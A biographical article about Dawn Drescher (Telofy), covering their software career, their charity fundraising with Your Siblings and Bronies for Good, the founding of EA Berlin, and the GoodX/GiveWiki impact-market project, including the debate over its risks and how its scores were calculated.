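# Dawn Drescher (Telofy): career in software, charity and impact markets

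## What Drescher's own profiles say about their career

Dawn Drescher is a software engineer who has run charities and cofounded GoodX, a company that set out to build impact markets. In an impact market, investors fund charitable projects early and get their money back if a funder later buys the results. Drescher is known chiefly for that idea and for GiveWiki, the GoodX platform that ranked AI safety projects by the donors who had backed them. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. Drescher has also written for years on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a site about reasoning and artificial intelligence with many of the same readers.

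Drescher long went by Telofy on both sites, and the web addresses of both accounts still contain that name. Older records give an earlier first name, Denis. In a profile from the GiveWiki years, Drescher gave their pronouns as "she or they" and said they still used the earlier name and the pseudonym in some places.

Drescher spent years earning to give, which means taking a paid job in order to donate much of the income. Some members of effective altruism (EA) do this. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Drescher gave to support work on invertebrate welfare and on s-risks from AI. An s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering, far more than all suffering so far. Concern about s-risks often goes with suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give reducing suffering special or overriding weight.

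Drescher's current profile opens with a paraphrase of Bertrand Russell's autobiography, in which his unbearable pity for the suffering of mankind becomes "unbearable pity for the suffering of all sentient beings". Many people who hold no suffering-focused theory could agree with that sentence, but the causes Drescher chose to fund also suggest suffering-focused sympathies.

### The 2026 self-description and its dates

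Drescher's fullest account of their career is the EA Forum profile they had posted by early June 2026. They report an MSc in computer science, work as a senior quantitative software engineer, and 16 years of professional experience (26 years "total"). They say they have spent 16 years in the charity world, 12 in EA, and 11 in animal rights and AI safety. They also list running two charities, founding the local group EA Berlin, and working at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* describes the center's work as research and community building to reduce s-risk.

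Drescher gives no calendar years for any of this. Counting back from 2026 suggests that they began both paid software work and charity work in about 2010, joined EA in about 2014, and became involved in animal rights and AI safety in about 2015. The 26 years would reach back to about 2000 and presumably include programming as a hobby or as a student, though Drescher doesn't explain the figure. These inferred dates could each be off by a year or more, since people round such numbers and forget to update them.

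The date Drescher gives for finding the movement has some support besides their own memory. Their entry in a November 2025 copy of the EA Forum's *People directory* is labelled "Joined 10y ago", which puts the account at about 2015, a plausible year or so after the date they give. The entry also lists them as having 6 to 15 years of work experience. That range only just fits a start in 2010, and it adds little because members choose it themselves.

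If the two counts of 16 years are right, Drescher has done charity work throughout their software career, rather than moving from industry into charity. For some of that time, their software work paid for their donations.

### The software career

Engineering is the least documented part of Drescher's career. Their profiles on the two sites don't name any company that employed them as an engineer, any software project from those jobs or any university. Drescher doesn't mention the industry either, though "quantitative" in a job title often suggests finance or statistical modelling. Drescher is the only source for the degree, the job title and the years.

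Drescher's comments contain a few traces of technical work. In a discussion of which programming language would suit a proposed AI safety system, they recommended Haskell, which is popular with mathematically minded programmers. They recalled enjoying writing correctness proofs for simple Haskell programs at university, which meant proving mathematically that a program does what it is meant to do. Elsewhere on LessWrong, they answered a reader's detailed questions about how GiveWiki computed its scores and mentioned that they had imported the public grants of several large funders into it. GiveWiki is the only software product that Drescher publicly puts their name to, and these answers suggest that Drescher worked on it directly, though they don't show what Drescher did in earlier jobs.

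Drescher's own view of those jobs may explain the silence. In *Dawn Drescher’s Quick takes*, a page of short notes they began in 2020, Drescher wrote on 22 May 2026 about the money they earn "at a random company". On this view, the employer hardly matters, because a salary from any company turns into donations instead of going to somebody with no interest in charity.

It is unclear how long Drescher spent earning to give. In the profile they used until the spring of 2026, they wrote of "a few years". In the May 2026 note, they wrote that they could survive "many years" of it without losing their values, because they had managed it before. Both phrases could describe a period of, say, five or six years, but Drescher gives no dates or sums in either place. Neither text shows that they spent all 16 of their professional years this way, and some of those years went into running GoodX.

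### Three profiles and their order

Drescher has rewritten their EA Forum profile at least twice in recent years, each time almost completely changing the description of their work. They first described themselves as the cofounder of GiveWiki, then as a developer of a chatbot meant to complement therapy, and then as someone looking for a job in grantmaking, which involves deciding which projects a fund should pay for. The table lists five surviving copies of the profile from oldest to newest. Karma is the Forum's running total of readers' votes on a member's posts and comments.

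| Drescher's work at the time | Karma | Newest post in the copy | Date of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounder of GiveWiki | 2,564 | no post list | undated |
| Cofounder of GiveWiki | 2,583 | no post list | November 2025 |
| Developing a mental health chatbot | 2,609 | 1 December 2025 | 11 May 2026 |
| Developing a mental health chatbot | 2,668 | 7 May 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
| Seeking grantmaking roles | 2,705 | 7 May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |

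The last two dates are in the wrong order, and anyone relying on the latest copy would conclude that Drescher was building a chatbot in late June 2026. A copy's date shows only when somebody fetched it. These three later copies come from GreaterWrong, a site that republishes the EA Forum and sometimes appears to serve old stored pages. The copy from 11 May is clearly an old page, because its list of posts stops at the previous December, although Drescher had published five posts between 24 April and 7 May.

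Karma gives a better order, because an active member's total tends to rise. It is still imperfect, since readers can also vote things down. Between the two newest texts, the score of Drescher's post "Soil and Sea" fell from 27 to 24, although Drescher's total karma rose.

The page from 22 June was very probably already several weeks old when someone fetched it, because it shows fewer comments than the copy from 5 June, and comments rarely disappear. "The Psychopath, the Nematode, and the Arahant", which Drescher posted on 4 May 2026, has one comment in the 22 June copy and seven in the 5 June copy. "Soil and Sea" has two comments in the 22 June copy and three in the 5 June copy. For the dates to be right, readers would have had to delete seven comments across the two posts while Drescher lost 37 points of karma.

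So Drescher switched from the chatbot text to the grantmaking text between 7 May, the date of the newest post in the older version, and 5 June. The earlier switch, from GiveWiki to the chatbot, is harder to date. In a May 2025 copy of Drescher's similar LessWrong profile, they were still working on impact markets, and by March 2026 they had switched to the chatbot text there. The GiveWiki entry in the Forum's directory is from November 2025, but that page may also have been out of date when someone copied it, so Drescher wrote the text in November at the latest.

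A profile is also a poor guide to when a job ended. Drescher's last full post about GiveWiki on the Forum is dated 7 December 2023, and their next full post on any subject came in August 2025. In August 2024 they published a long note there on their practical ethics, but it doesn't mention GiveWiki. Most of the work on GiveWiki may well have ended while Drescher's profile still described them as its cofounder.

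Each rewrite also dropped a lot, so each version gives only about a third of the story. In the chatbot version, Drescher left out GiveWiki and said only that they had founded or worked for several charities. In the newest version, they don't mention the chatbot and refer to GiveWiki only as a "crowdsourced, market-based charity evaluator" that they launched "previously".

### Looking for a grantmaking job in 2026

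According to the newest available profile, Drescher has no current position. They write that they are looking for grantmaking roles in AI safety, in the overlap of AI and animals, and in grantmaking infrastructure. They also list three missions, all related to AI.

This was a change of habit for Drescher. In a note of 22 May 2026, written within four weeks of changing the profile, they explained that for 12 years they had "almost always" avoided applying for jobs in effective altruism, although such jobs often looked like dream jobs. Their main reason was that they might displace a better candidate. If a charity would otherwise have hired someone even slightly better, Drescher's work there would do harm on balance. The other candidate might not fall back on earning to give, either, and might instead drift into ordinary work or, in the worst case, into making AI systems more capable. Drescher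 trusted themselves to keep donating through years at an ordinary company, so staying out seemed the better choice.

Drescher drew some working rules from this. They would apply only to organisations with enough money and managers to hire everyone above a certain standard. They would go into grantmaking at the start of a funding boom and earn to give during a bust. Or they would wait until somebody approached them, since that person would already have judged them a good fit.

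By May 2026, Drescher had found a weak point in this argument. It assumes that the next person in line is probably both more able than Drescher and more likely to abandon the cause, an odd combination to expect. Friends who hire for EA charities had also told Drescher that some applicants lie about their qualifications, so declining to apply might let a liar get the job.

Drescher wrote this account in retrospect, just as they were starting to look for work, so they probably tidied it up somewhat. It does help explain why they spent a long stretch in ordinary software jobs and only a few spells on the staff of other people's charities. "Almost always" allows for the Center on Long-Term Risk as an exception.

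Their comments from the following weeks show them acting on the new view, though without much optimism. QURI, a small organisation that makes software for estimation and forecasting, had announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would keep its main tools running but stop developing new ones. By 19 June Drescher had offered to take it over. They called this a plan B in case their return to AI safety grantmaking failed, which they thought "most likely". They wanted QURI to move from quantification towards ranking and clustering, and to incubate projects that would later become separate organisations. They had in mind a budget of about $1 million over two years. QURI's founder was friendly but rather discouraging, saying that there were no staff and little intellectual property to take over, and that QURI had struggled to raise money even though it had mostly asked for much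 less than $1 million.

The other opening was closer to what Drescher wanted. *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, an EA Forum post, argues that funders ask too much of applicants, who must work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and then put themselves forward to run it. It proposes that specialists called field strategists do the first two steps instead. "Hi, that's me!" Drescher replied in a comment that was up by mid-July, adding that they had applied for such a job. They wrote that they had spent five to eight years pitching ideas in the hope that someone else would carry them out, and had found it exasperating.

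Drescher didn't name the employer, but it was almost certainly Atlas Computing, since the post links to its vacancy. Atlas Computing is a nonprofit that creates new organisations to deal with severe risks from AI. Its *Field Strategist* advertisement is for a full-time remote job paying $140,000 to $200,000 a year. The strategist maps a neglected problem, drafts milestones, finds early funders and recruits an experienced person to take charge.

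It is unknown whether Drescher got the job, and there is no record of any appointment after June 2026, at Atlas Computing or elsewhere. Their profile still listed them as looking for roles after they posted that comment. In what seems to be a later comment, they joked about their place in a ranking of donors and promised to climb it "when I have a real income again".

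## Charity work, EA Berlin and the Foundational Research Institute

Drescher says they have spent 16 years in the charity world, which dates their start to Your Siblings, a small German nonprofit that Lisa Wiese founded on 26 September 2010. Drescher gave that date in Telofy's *Your Siblings*, a short page written for a partner organisation, and Your Siblings (2014) gave the same one. Drescher called Wiese the group's driving force and said their own role had changed from founding member to second chair over the following year. Drescher had also become a "hopelessly enamored brony", which mattered a good deal for the fundraising.

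### Your Siblings and its donation system

Your Siblings paid for small aid projects, mostly in East Africa. According to its *About us* page, a project had to meet an urgent need, belong to a local nonprofit, have a fixed budget and support itself once it was running. Members visited the charities and got to know their managers. Each charity then split its project into needs and put a price on each, with a margin of about 10 to 20% for unexpected costs. The first project was a clinic in Uganda that cost €22,096. Later ones included a village for street children in Burundi and chicken farms to support orphanages in Tanzania and Uganda.

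According to Drescher's *Author archives*, a collection of their posts on the nonprofit's website, the general assembly unanimously elected them second chair on 29 October 2011, while Wiese stayed on as first chair. This is Drescher's own account, but they published it on the website of the body that had elected them. The following spring, *Bronies for Good Charity Livestream*, on the fan news site Equestria Daily, called Telofy "second chair and founding member of Your Siblings". The post reprinted an announcement by the fundraiser's organisers, so it adds little independent support, but it shows that the people working with Drescher described them the same way.

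Drescher also explained how the website divided donations. Under the rules in Your Siblings' *Donation System*, people could give to a single need, a project or all projects at once, but the system always recorded the money against particular needs, so it had to split the broader gifts.

Suppose a clinic needs thermometers for €40, mattresses for €120 and a solar panel for €300, and a donor gives it €200. The system starts with the cheapest need, so it pays €40 for the thermometers, then €120 for the mattresses, and puts the last €40 towards the solar panel, which still lacks €260. If the donor had given the €200 for mattresses only, the surplus €80 would have become a gift to the clinic, with the same result. Drescher described the aim as getting things done, and this rule quickly produces fully funded needs.

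Drescher wanted gifts to all projects to be divided as justly as possible, so each project received a share in proportion to its total budget. For example, if three projects have budgets of €1,000, €3,000 and €6,000 and somebody gives €1,000, the shares are €100, €300 and €600. If the first project already has €950, it can take only €50, so the system divides the other €50 between the remaining two in the ratio of their budgets. They get another €16.66 and €33.33, and one cent is left over for a later round.

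Telofy's *Donation Allocation in Python*, dated 4 September 2011, is a working demonstration of this second rule, and Drescher wrote another version in Haskell. The website's actual program was more complex, and Drescher doesn't say who wrote it, but the Python demonstration is public code by Drescher that is much older than GiveWiki.

Because the rule bases each project's share on its whole budget and not on the amount still missing, a nearly finished project receives money as fast as an equally large one that has just started. An expensive project also gets more than a cheap one, regardless of how much good each would do per euro. This is reasonable enough for a group that has already vetted all its projects and means to finish every one. Your Siblings dropped the system in October 2014 because it moved its projects to the donation site Betterplace, which had simpler rules.

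### Bronies for Good and the sums it raised

Bronies are adult fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Bronies for Good organised charity drives among them, starting with a small blood drive in about 2011, and supported Your Siblings' Christmas campaign that December. In spring 2012 it launched Seeds of Kindness, a fundraiser for Your Siblings' projects. Donors could download a 41-song album recorded by musicians from the fandom, and the most generous donors chose from prizes such as plush toys and paintings. More albums followed, along with auctions at fan conventions.

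Nothing suggests that Drescher founded Bronies for Good, which in 2012 still described Your Siblings as its partner. But "Denis D." opened the main donation page, *Seeds of Kindness*, on Betterplace on 25 April 2012. By 2015 Drescher referred to Bronies for Good as "us" and was running its convention booths. It is almost certainly one of the two charities that, according to Drescher's profile, they "ran" to raise money through events, music and art. "Ran" fits 2015 better than 2012, when Wiese led one group and a separate team organised the other.

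In Bronies for Good's *Seeds of Kindness 2*, a series of posts from 2012, the organisers first reported a total of over €37,000 ($47,000) and then one of over €47,000 ($60,000). The larger total includes money from gaming livestreams and the auctions at a convention called GalaCon. Drescher later put the auctions at €7,545, which leaves about €2,500 for the livestreams and anything else.

In *Bronies raise $57,000 for African orphans*, a Daily Dot report, Alfonso reached another figure by adding $10,000 for the second album to the earlier $47,000. The second album was for the Safe Project, an orphanage in Uganda to which Bronies for Good had already promised that summer's livestream and auction money. The $57,000 and the $60,000 therefore probably include mostly the same money.

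Later in 2012, Bronies for Good announced that the second fundraiser had reached €11,000 and needed another €13,000. Together these sums roughly equal the orphanage's whole budget, so the €11,000 probably includes the money raised in the summer. If so, the total for the year up to then was about €48,000, because some €10,000 of the €11,000 was already counted in the €47,000.

The Betterplace page raised €40,890.23 from 2,159 donations, or about €19 each. Although the page was still in use in January 2015, this is less than the 2012 total, presumably because auction money and other donations didn't pass through it. The amounts it lists for five projects add up to €809 less than its own total, with no stated reason.

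The table combines these reports with the convention accounts in Drescher's *Latest entries* (2015), a feed of the Your Siblings blog.

| Date | Source of the money | For | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2012 | Seeds of Kindness | Clinic in Uganda, village in Burundi, orphanage in Tanzania | over €37,000 |
| Summer 2012 | Livestreams and GalaCon auctions | Safe Project | about €10,000 |
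| Late 2012 | Seeds of Kindness 2 | Safe Project | €11,000, probably including the row above |
| 2013 | GalaCon | Seeds of Kindness | €14,326 |
| 2014 | GalaCon | Seeds of Kindness | €12,378 |
| April 2015 | Brony Fair | Against Malaria Foundation | €1,068 |
| August 2015 | GalaCon | Against Malaria Foundation | €20,027 |
| August 2015 | Czequestria | Against Malaria Foundation | €3,865 |
| November 2015 | First days of the *Building Bridges* album | Against Malaria Foundation | over $3,000, with matching funds |

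In June 2015, Bronies for Good said it had raised over $200,000 in total. The table covers much less because it leaves out most online donations after 2012. As a rough check, counters on Your Siblings' web pages show six fully funded projects with a combined cost of about €112,000, and another counter, probably for the Against Malaria Foundation, shows €38,278. Together these come to about $192,000 at the exchange rate Bronies for Good used in 2012. The counters are undated and may include donations from outside the fandom or from after June 2015. The $200,000 claim seems plausible but may be slightly too high.

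### The move to the Against Malaria Foundation

In December 2014 the fundraiser switched to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, had just put the foundation back among its top recommendations. According to Your Siblings' *Against Malaria Foundation Back in GiveWell Pole Position* (2014), the group had made its choice earlier, while GiveWell still doubted that the foundation could use much more money. The group's own research had persuaded it that the foundation had since answered GiveWell's wider concerns.

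It isn't clear who wrote that post. Drescher's name is on the later posts making the case to donors, dated from 17 December 2014 to 29 November 2015. Several of these are newsletters that use "we" and also went out through Bronies for Good, so other people may have helped with them. The reports from convention booths are more clearly Drescher's own work, because they use "Sara Nowak and I" or "Sara and me".

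The argument in the newsletters is standard effective altruism. Drescher wrote that some ways of helping avert up to 1,000 times as much suffering as others for the same money, so the choice of charity usually matters more than the size of the gift. They concluded that the average donation of $40 could do as much good as $4,000 to $40,000 given to a less effective charity. This was fundraising copy, and it emphasizes the top of the range. "Up to 1,000" describes the widest gap between two options, and the gap between a typical donor's first and second choices would probably be smaller.

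In November 2015 Drescher applied the same reasoning to overheads. If one charity spends 60% of its budget on its programme and another spends 90%, the second is only 1.5 times better by that measure, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100 or 1,000. The argument is good, but awkward for Your Siblings, which promised on all its web pages to forward 100% of donations.

Under the 2011 donation system, a general gift went to every open project in proportion to its cost, but Drescher was now asking everyone to support a single charity because it did more good per dollar. Your Siblings didn't formally give up its earlier approach, and marked each project with a seal showing whether its own members or GiveWell had vetted it.

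Drescher also used the conventions to promote effective altruism. At Brony Fair in Berlin in April 2015, they and Nowak handed out leaflets about it and planned to measure the response. At first, the 157 Bronies for Good flyers they distributed had led to no online donations and one website visit, though Drescher noted that some readers might have donated at the booth. The two continued their outreach, and Bronies for Good's *GalaCon 2015* (2015) names "Nino and Denis" as the people who ran that year's booth, where they gave away 435 charity guides. The booth also supplied 11 copies of a handbook on effective altruism, compared with 95 of a pony comic anthology.

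All of this money went to help people in poor countries. Drescher writes in their profile that the two charities, Your Siblings and Bronies for Good, also made grants for animal rights, but the blog posts up to the end of 2015 don't mention any. The closest is a February 2015 newsletter item about another group's fundraising for animal charities. Any such grants probably came later.

### EA Berlin

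Drescher's claim to have founded EA Berlin is fairly well supported. On 17 April 2015 they wrote on the Your Siblings blog, "I'm organizing a meetup for effective altruism in Berlin". This was the second meeting, planned for two days later in a room lent by VEBU, a German vegetarian association. *Discussion article for the meetup : EA Berlin #2* (Telofy, 2015) advertised the same event on the EA Forum and gave Drescher's Your Siblings address as the contact.

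The third meeting was on 24 May. Drescher then announced meetings every second Sunday from 7 June, with a loose agenda that members would vote on (Your Siblings, *Future Effective Altruism Berlin Meetups*, 2015). The group had a regular schedule within about two months.

No notice of the group's first meeting is known. The group began by April 2015, perhaps only a few weeks before, and somebody else could have helped to start it. Outside evidence for the meetings comes from the Berlin Rationalist Community's page *lesswrong rationality waitbutwhy slatestarcodex berlin*, which lists biweekly effective altruism meetups at the VEBU offices but doesn't name Drescher. Drescher organised the earliest meeting on record, and no one else is known to have claimed the role of founder.

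Effective Altruism Berlin seems to have grown since it was founded. It now describes itself as a relatively large community that usually holds at least one event a week and occasionally a conference, EAGx Berlin.

### The Foundational Research Institute and earning to give

Much less is known about Drescher's time at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Gloor's *Our Mission*, an old statement of the institute's aims, describes its work as research on how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. The institute published essays and papers, made grants and advised policymakers. It was concerned with animals and possible artificial minds as well as people, and held that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering.

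The institute focused mainly on AI smarter than humans, for which Gloor gave two reasons. First, such an AI could invent other powerful technologies by itself, including ones for colonising space quickly, and so spread suffering on a far larger scale than factory farming. Second, it would be much better than human societies at keeping its goals unchanged, so if people could influence those goals early on, the effects might last for millions of years, which is rare for anything people do today. The institute therefore looked for safety measures against the worst outcomes, and also considered work on international cooperation.

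The only available evidence of Drescher's role is a brief mention in their 2026 profile, and its wording suggests that they were there before the name change. They don't give a job title or dates, or say whether they did research, software or administration. Gloor doesn't mention Drescher, but he doesn't name any other staff either, so this doesn't show that they weren't there. A staff list from those years could settle what their role was.

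Drescher is also the only source for their years of earning to give. The institute would have been a natural recipient of Drescher's donations to s-risk work, but Drescher names no recipients, and it is unclear whether they donated before, during or after their time there.

Their choice of s-risks and invertebrate welfare suggests that their priorities had moved a long way from clinics and mosquito nets. An early sign came in June 2015, when the call for songs for *Building Bridges*, posted under Drescher's name, praised people who "care equally about feeling beings of all species and countries", although the album still raised money for malaria nets.

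In their May 2026 note on avoiding charity jobs, Drescher expressed one doubt about their own commitment. They are strongly drawn to helping people one at a time, and saw a risk of drifting into "something like therapy" and away from work that could help far more people. This inclination may have partly motivated their mental health chatbot.

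## GoodX and GiveWiki: the proposal, the main objection and the results

Drescher began working on impact markets in about June 2021. Their cofounders were Dony Christie and Matt Brooks, who was building another startup at the same time. A fourth collaborator, Kenny Bambridge, was on the team in March 2022, but by that summer only the three cofounders remained. By Drescher's account, they spent the first nine months almost entirely on theory, mostly on ways such a market could do harm. In March 2022 Drescher published the plan on the EA Forum in a very long post, "Toward Impact Markets". Small experiments followed that spring.

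GoodX was registered in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In 2023 Drescher sought investors rather than donors and offered them SAFEs, agreements under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later funding round. This fitted Drescher's hope that charities would one day incorporate in the same way and raise money from investors too. Some early money came through the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange. In a 2022 post, Drescher and Brooks described it as an investment that the fund's regranting programme had recommended. In another post from about that time, Drescher called what is presumably the same money a grant. Neither post gives the amount.

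### How an impact market would work

Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 to write a paper. A foundation that doesn't know her estimates that she has a 10% chance of success. If it funded ten such researchers directly, it would spend $200,000 and expect one good paper. An investor who has worked with her puts her chances at 20%. The investor pays the $20,000 and receives 80% of an impact certificate, a tradable claim to whatever money funders later pay for the paper's results. The researcher keeps the other 20%.

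If the paper fails, the investor loses $20,000 and the foundation pays nothing. If it succeeds, the foundation becomes a retroactive funder, a donor who pays for a project after its results are known. If the foundation buys the whole certificate for $150,000, the investor gets $120,000 and the researcher $30,000. A 20% chance of $120,000 is worth $24,000 on average, so the investor can expect to gain 20%. The foundation gets its good paper for $50,000 less than before and doesn't have to assess ten strangers.

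This works only because the investor knows something that the foundation doesn't. With a 10% chance of success, the investor's stake would be worth $12,000, and nobody would pay $20,000 for it. Drescher worked out the general condition in a 2022 post. The most a funder can sensibly pay is its own cost divided by its own estimate of the chance of success, so the investor's best possible return is:

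(investor's probability ÷ funder's probability) × (funder's cost ÷ investor's cost)

In the example this is 2 × 1, so the investor could at most double the money. The researcher's share and the foundation's saving reduce the return to 1.2 times the investment. If the foundation took two years to pay, and ordinary investments returned 10% a year, the investor could earn 1.21 times the investment elsewhere, and the paper would no longer be worth backing.

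Investors can make almost no profit on safe projects. If the investor thinks a project is 99.5% likely to succeed and the funder thinks 99%, the investor's best return is about half a percent. Drescher therefore recommended impact markets for small, young and speculative projects, not for charities with long track records.

They had high hopes for projects of that kind. *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, which Drescher posted in April 2023, uses a rough model to estimate an efficiency gain of 60 to 11,000 times over existing funding, though Drescher thought the range was probably too high. In the example above, the foundation saves only a quarter of its money. A much larger gain would have to come from saving staff time and from finding good projects that the foundation would otherwise have missed.

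In *Impact Markets*, a blog post about the practical details, Scott Alexander liked the idea for a similar reason: it is much easier to see which projects worked than to predict which ones will. But he was unsure who should get the profits. If founders generally kept half of their certificates, every project would cost funders twice as much. He gave the example of an AI safety researcher whose work foundations might value at $10 million a year, but who earns an ordinary engineer's salary. In a successful impact market, funders might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same research.

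### Ofer's objection

Ofer, an EA Forum member who had been discussing the plan with Drescher, published a critical post about it while the team's first contest was running. The main objection is that retroactive funders pay for good outcomes, but nobody has to pay for bad ones. An investor can lose only the original stake, however much damage the project does.

Suppose a risky project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of doing great good and a 90% chance of doing equally great harm. It is harmful on average. But if funders would pay $1 million for the good outcome, an investor would receive $100,000 on average, twice the amount invested. Someone who backed a hundred such projects would probably get rich. The incentive is even worse when the potential harm is human extinction, because the investor would be dead and the lost money wouldn't matter to them.

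Drescher had already described this problem in "Toward Impact Markets" and called it a "distribution mismatch". Drescher's disagreement with Ofer was about whether the safeguards would work.

The main safeguard was a rule for retroactive funders, which Drescher called attributed impact and later renamed the Impact Attribution Norm. Under this rule, an action is worth the lower of two estimates: the good people could reasonably expect from it beforehand, and the good they expect once they have seen the results. In a comment on the contest announcement by Drescher and Brooks, Drescher called the first estimate a ceiling on any later price, however well things turn out.

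The full definition also counts the interests of everyone affected, regardless of species or century, and rewards gains from moral trade, meaning results that people with conflicting values would accept as a compromise. It compares the action with the ordinary course of events, so that nobody can threaten to do damage and then sell the impact of holding back. Sellers must make the case for their own certificates.

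Under this rule the risky project above is worthless even if it turns out well by luck, because its expected value at the start was negative. If every funder applied the rule and judged the past accurately, investors would have no reason to back such projects. So the rule answers the objection in theory, but both conditions are hard to meet. People who know that a project went well tend to overestimate how good an idea it was. Drescher's post suggests letting people bet on a project's value before it starts, so that funders can later look up the old odds. Funders may also ignore the rule or never hear of it, and Drescher conceded that it works only to the extent that funders adopt it.

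Ofer expected many funders to use a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like. The team's own contest gave some support to this worry. Drescher and Brooks asked for posts that were "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky", but they mentioned attributed impact only under "Other less important details". When Ofer pointed this out, Drescher answered that long explanations put readers off, and that people can shop for groceries without understanding how the shop schedules its deliveries. That approach is sensible for a small contest, but a large market would need a great many funders to understand the rule and stick to it.

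The other safeguards relied on the team's control of its website, an ordinary web app with a central database. The team could hide any certificate or shut the site down. Drescher was prepared to review every certificate, suggested admitting sellers and investors by invitation only, and offered Ofer a place on a review committee. Ofer agreed that an invitation-only market seemed safer.

These measures seem good enough for a small market, since the worst likely result of a blogging contest is a bad blog post. It is less clear what would happen if the idea caught on. Drescher had written in "Toward Impact Markets" that a blockchain version would probably be "the culmination of our efforts one day", and Ofer worried about creating a market that nobody could shut down. Curators can also make honest mistakes. Ofer gave the example of certificates in organisations like OpenAI. Out of 100 well-meaning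 funders, a few would probably judge such an organisation to be beneficial, and those few would set the price because they would bid the most. Drescher replied that altruistic funders already gave money to such organisations directly, so a market wouldn't change much.

Drescher also argued that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already promise rewards for dangerous work. They compared their site to a new bazaar. If its owners make it harder to sell stolen goods there than elsewhere, thieves will stay away and theft won't increase. Ofer replied that most people who would use an impact market wouldn't otherwise fund anything retroactively, and that a successful market would encourage others to start their own. Ofer's argument is stronger, because the danger comes largely from well-meaning people attracted by a profitable new mechanism, and safeguards against bad actors don't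 address that.

The team changed its plans slightly. It promised a regular working group on reducing risks and decided not to run another contest in July.

### The 2022 prize contest

The contest covered EA Forum posts from May and June 2022. The team planned to spend about $10,000 on shares in the impact of the best posts. For legal reasons the contest left out investors, so it tested only the last step of an impact market, in which a funder pays for finished work.

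Drescher's *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reports mixed results. The team offered to buy 20% of the impact of each of nine posts, and most of the authors accepted. The team turned down one other post because Drescher suspected it might do slight harm, so curation worked at this scale. But Drescher had expected about 40% of the entries to be new posts, and only 3 of the 20 valid entries were. The other 17 would almost certainly have existed without the contest.

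Alexander had the same doubt about this kind of scheme. He thought that without investors it was just a prize, which at best would encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Drescher concluded that investors were essential. A founder who sells shares cheaply at the start probably needs the money, which is some evidence that the project wouldn't happen without it.

The contest couldn't test that idea, but Alexander and the prediction market company Manifold Markets ran a separate trial with investors in 2023. According to *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, investors funded 18 forecasting projects in the hope of a share of at least $20,000 in retroactive grants. Some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others did far better than investors had predicted. So some people are willing to take these risks, at least on a small scale and among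 readers who like experiments.

### From certificates to GiveWiki

By April 2023 GoodX had given up on certificates and decided not to allow trade in anything that people could turn into dollars. The FAQ cites changes in the funding landscape in 2022, the year FTX collapsed and the Future Fund ended with it. It adds that most projects on the platform would need only $10,000 to $100,000, and that people would rarely trade certificates in such small projects. Drescher wanted to replace certificates with standard "impact credits", but GoodX would have had to register them with the US commodities regulator and couldn't afford to start the process, so it used scores instead.

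The new platform focused on AI safety. GoodX first called it AI Safety Impact Markets and renamed it AI Safety GiveWiki in the second half of 2023. Donors registered their past gifts, and the platform used the records of the most successful donors to recommend projects to everyone else. Donors could hope for influence and perhaps a prize, but they received nothing they could sell.

This removed most of the danger that Ofer had described, because investors could no longer profit from a lucky gamble, but it also removed the investors, who had been the main reason for having a market. GoodX still hoped to bring them back. In the first phase of its plan, paid evaluators would judge projects. In the second, which needed at least 100 active users a month, the best donors would share that job and use a play currency. In the third, people would trade impact credits for dollars. Ofer repeated the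 objection under the FAQ, asking whether Drescher really thought harm was "highly unlikely" if the effort became extremely influential. The question is fair for the third phase, but GoodX doesn't seem to have got beyond the first.

### How GiveWiki calculated its scores

Drescher's 2011 donation system at Your Siblings had divided money according to project budgets. GiveWiki tried to identify good judges instead, in three steps:

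1. Evaluators looked at what a project had produced and gave it credits.
2. Each donor to the project received a score based on the size of the gift, how early it came and the project's credits.
3. The project's "support score", which decided its place in the recommendations, depended on the gifts it had received and the standing of the people who gave them.

In one of Drescher's examples, Alex is the first donor to a project and Ash is the largest. The project later does well, and Ash and Alex take the top two places in the donor ranking. Other donors can then see what those two support next.

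Scores that count the size of gifts favour the rich, so Drescher based a donor's influence on rank instead of score. They called this weight the "inverse rank", meaning the rank counted from the bottom, not one divided by the rank. With 92 donors, the first would have a weight of 92, the second 91 and the last 1. A donor who had given a thousand times as much as the next would therefore have a weight only one higher.

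GiveWiki also ignored any donor who accounted for more than 90% of the influence on a project. Suppose, leaving aside the size and timing of gifts, that a project's only supporters are the top donor (weight 92) and the donor in 90th place (weight 3). The top donor has 97% of the influence, so GiveWiki ignores them and counts only the other donor's small weight. The rule stopped one person from deciding the recommendations, but it also meant that the best-ranked donor's support could have no effect until others supported the project too. A reader noticed a sharp drop in support after the 22nd project, and Drescher thought this rule had caused it.

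The system relied on rather few evaluations. For the round in late 2023, Drescher recruited ten outside evaluators, but some of them didn't have time. Only two pieces of work received more than two evaluations, so the team discarded the scores for individual pieces of work and relied on the credits that evaluators had given to whole projects. AI Safety Events came second on credits but didn't make the top recommendations because too few of its donors had registered. The credits also didn't reflect what a project had cost. Drescher advised a confused reader not to focus too much on the credits.

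### Pledges, imported grants and money moved

GiveWiki's most prominent figure was the combined yearly budget of donors who said they might use it. These are the known totals from 2023.

| Date | Potential donations | Interested donors |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2023 | $200,000 | not stated |
| About September 2023 | $391,000 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023 | $614,401 | about 50 |
| Late 2023 | over $700,000 | over 50 |

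None of this money was committed. When the total stood at $391,000, the platform listed about 50 projects, and Drescher guessed that 10% of the money would actually be donated, which comes to less than $1,000 per project. But in a comment on *AI Safety Impact Markets*, the write-up of a talk they gave that year, Drescher described independent researchers living on savings or sharing housing, for whom a little extra money might pay for another quarter's work. The one firm commitment Drescher reported was a separate $50,000 from Greg Colbourn, for projects seeking a moratorium on building human-level AI. It is unclear whether any of it went to projects on the platform.

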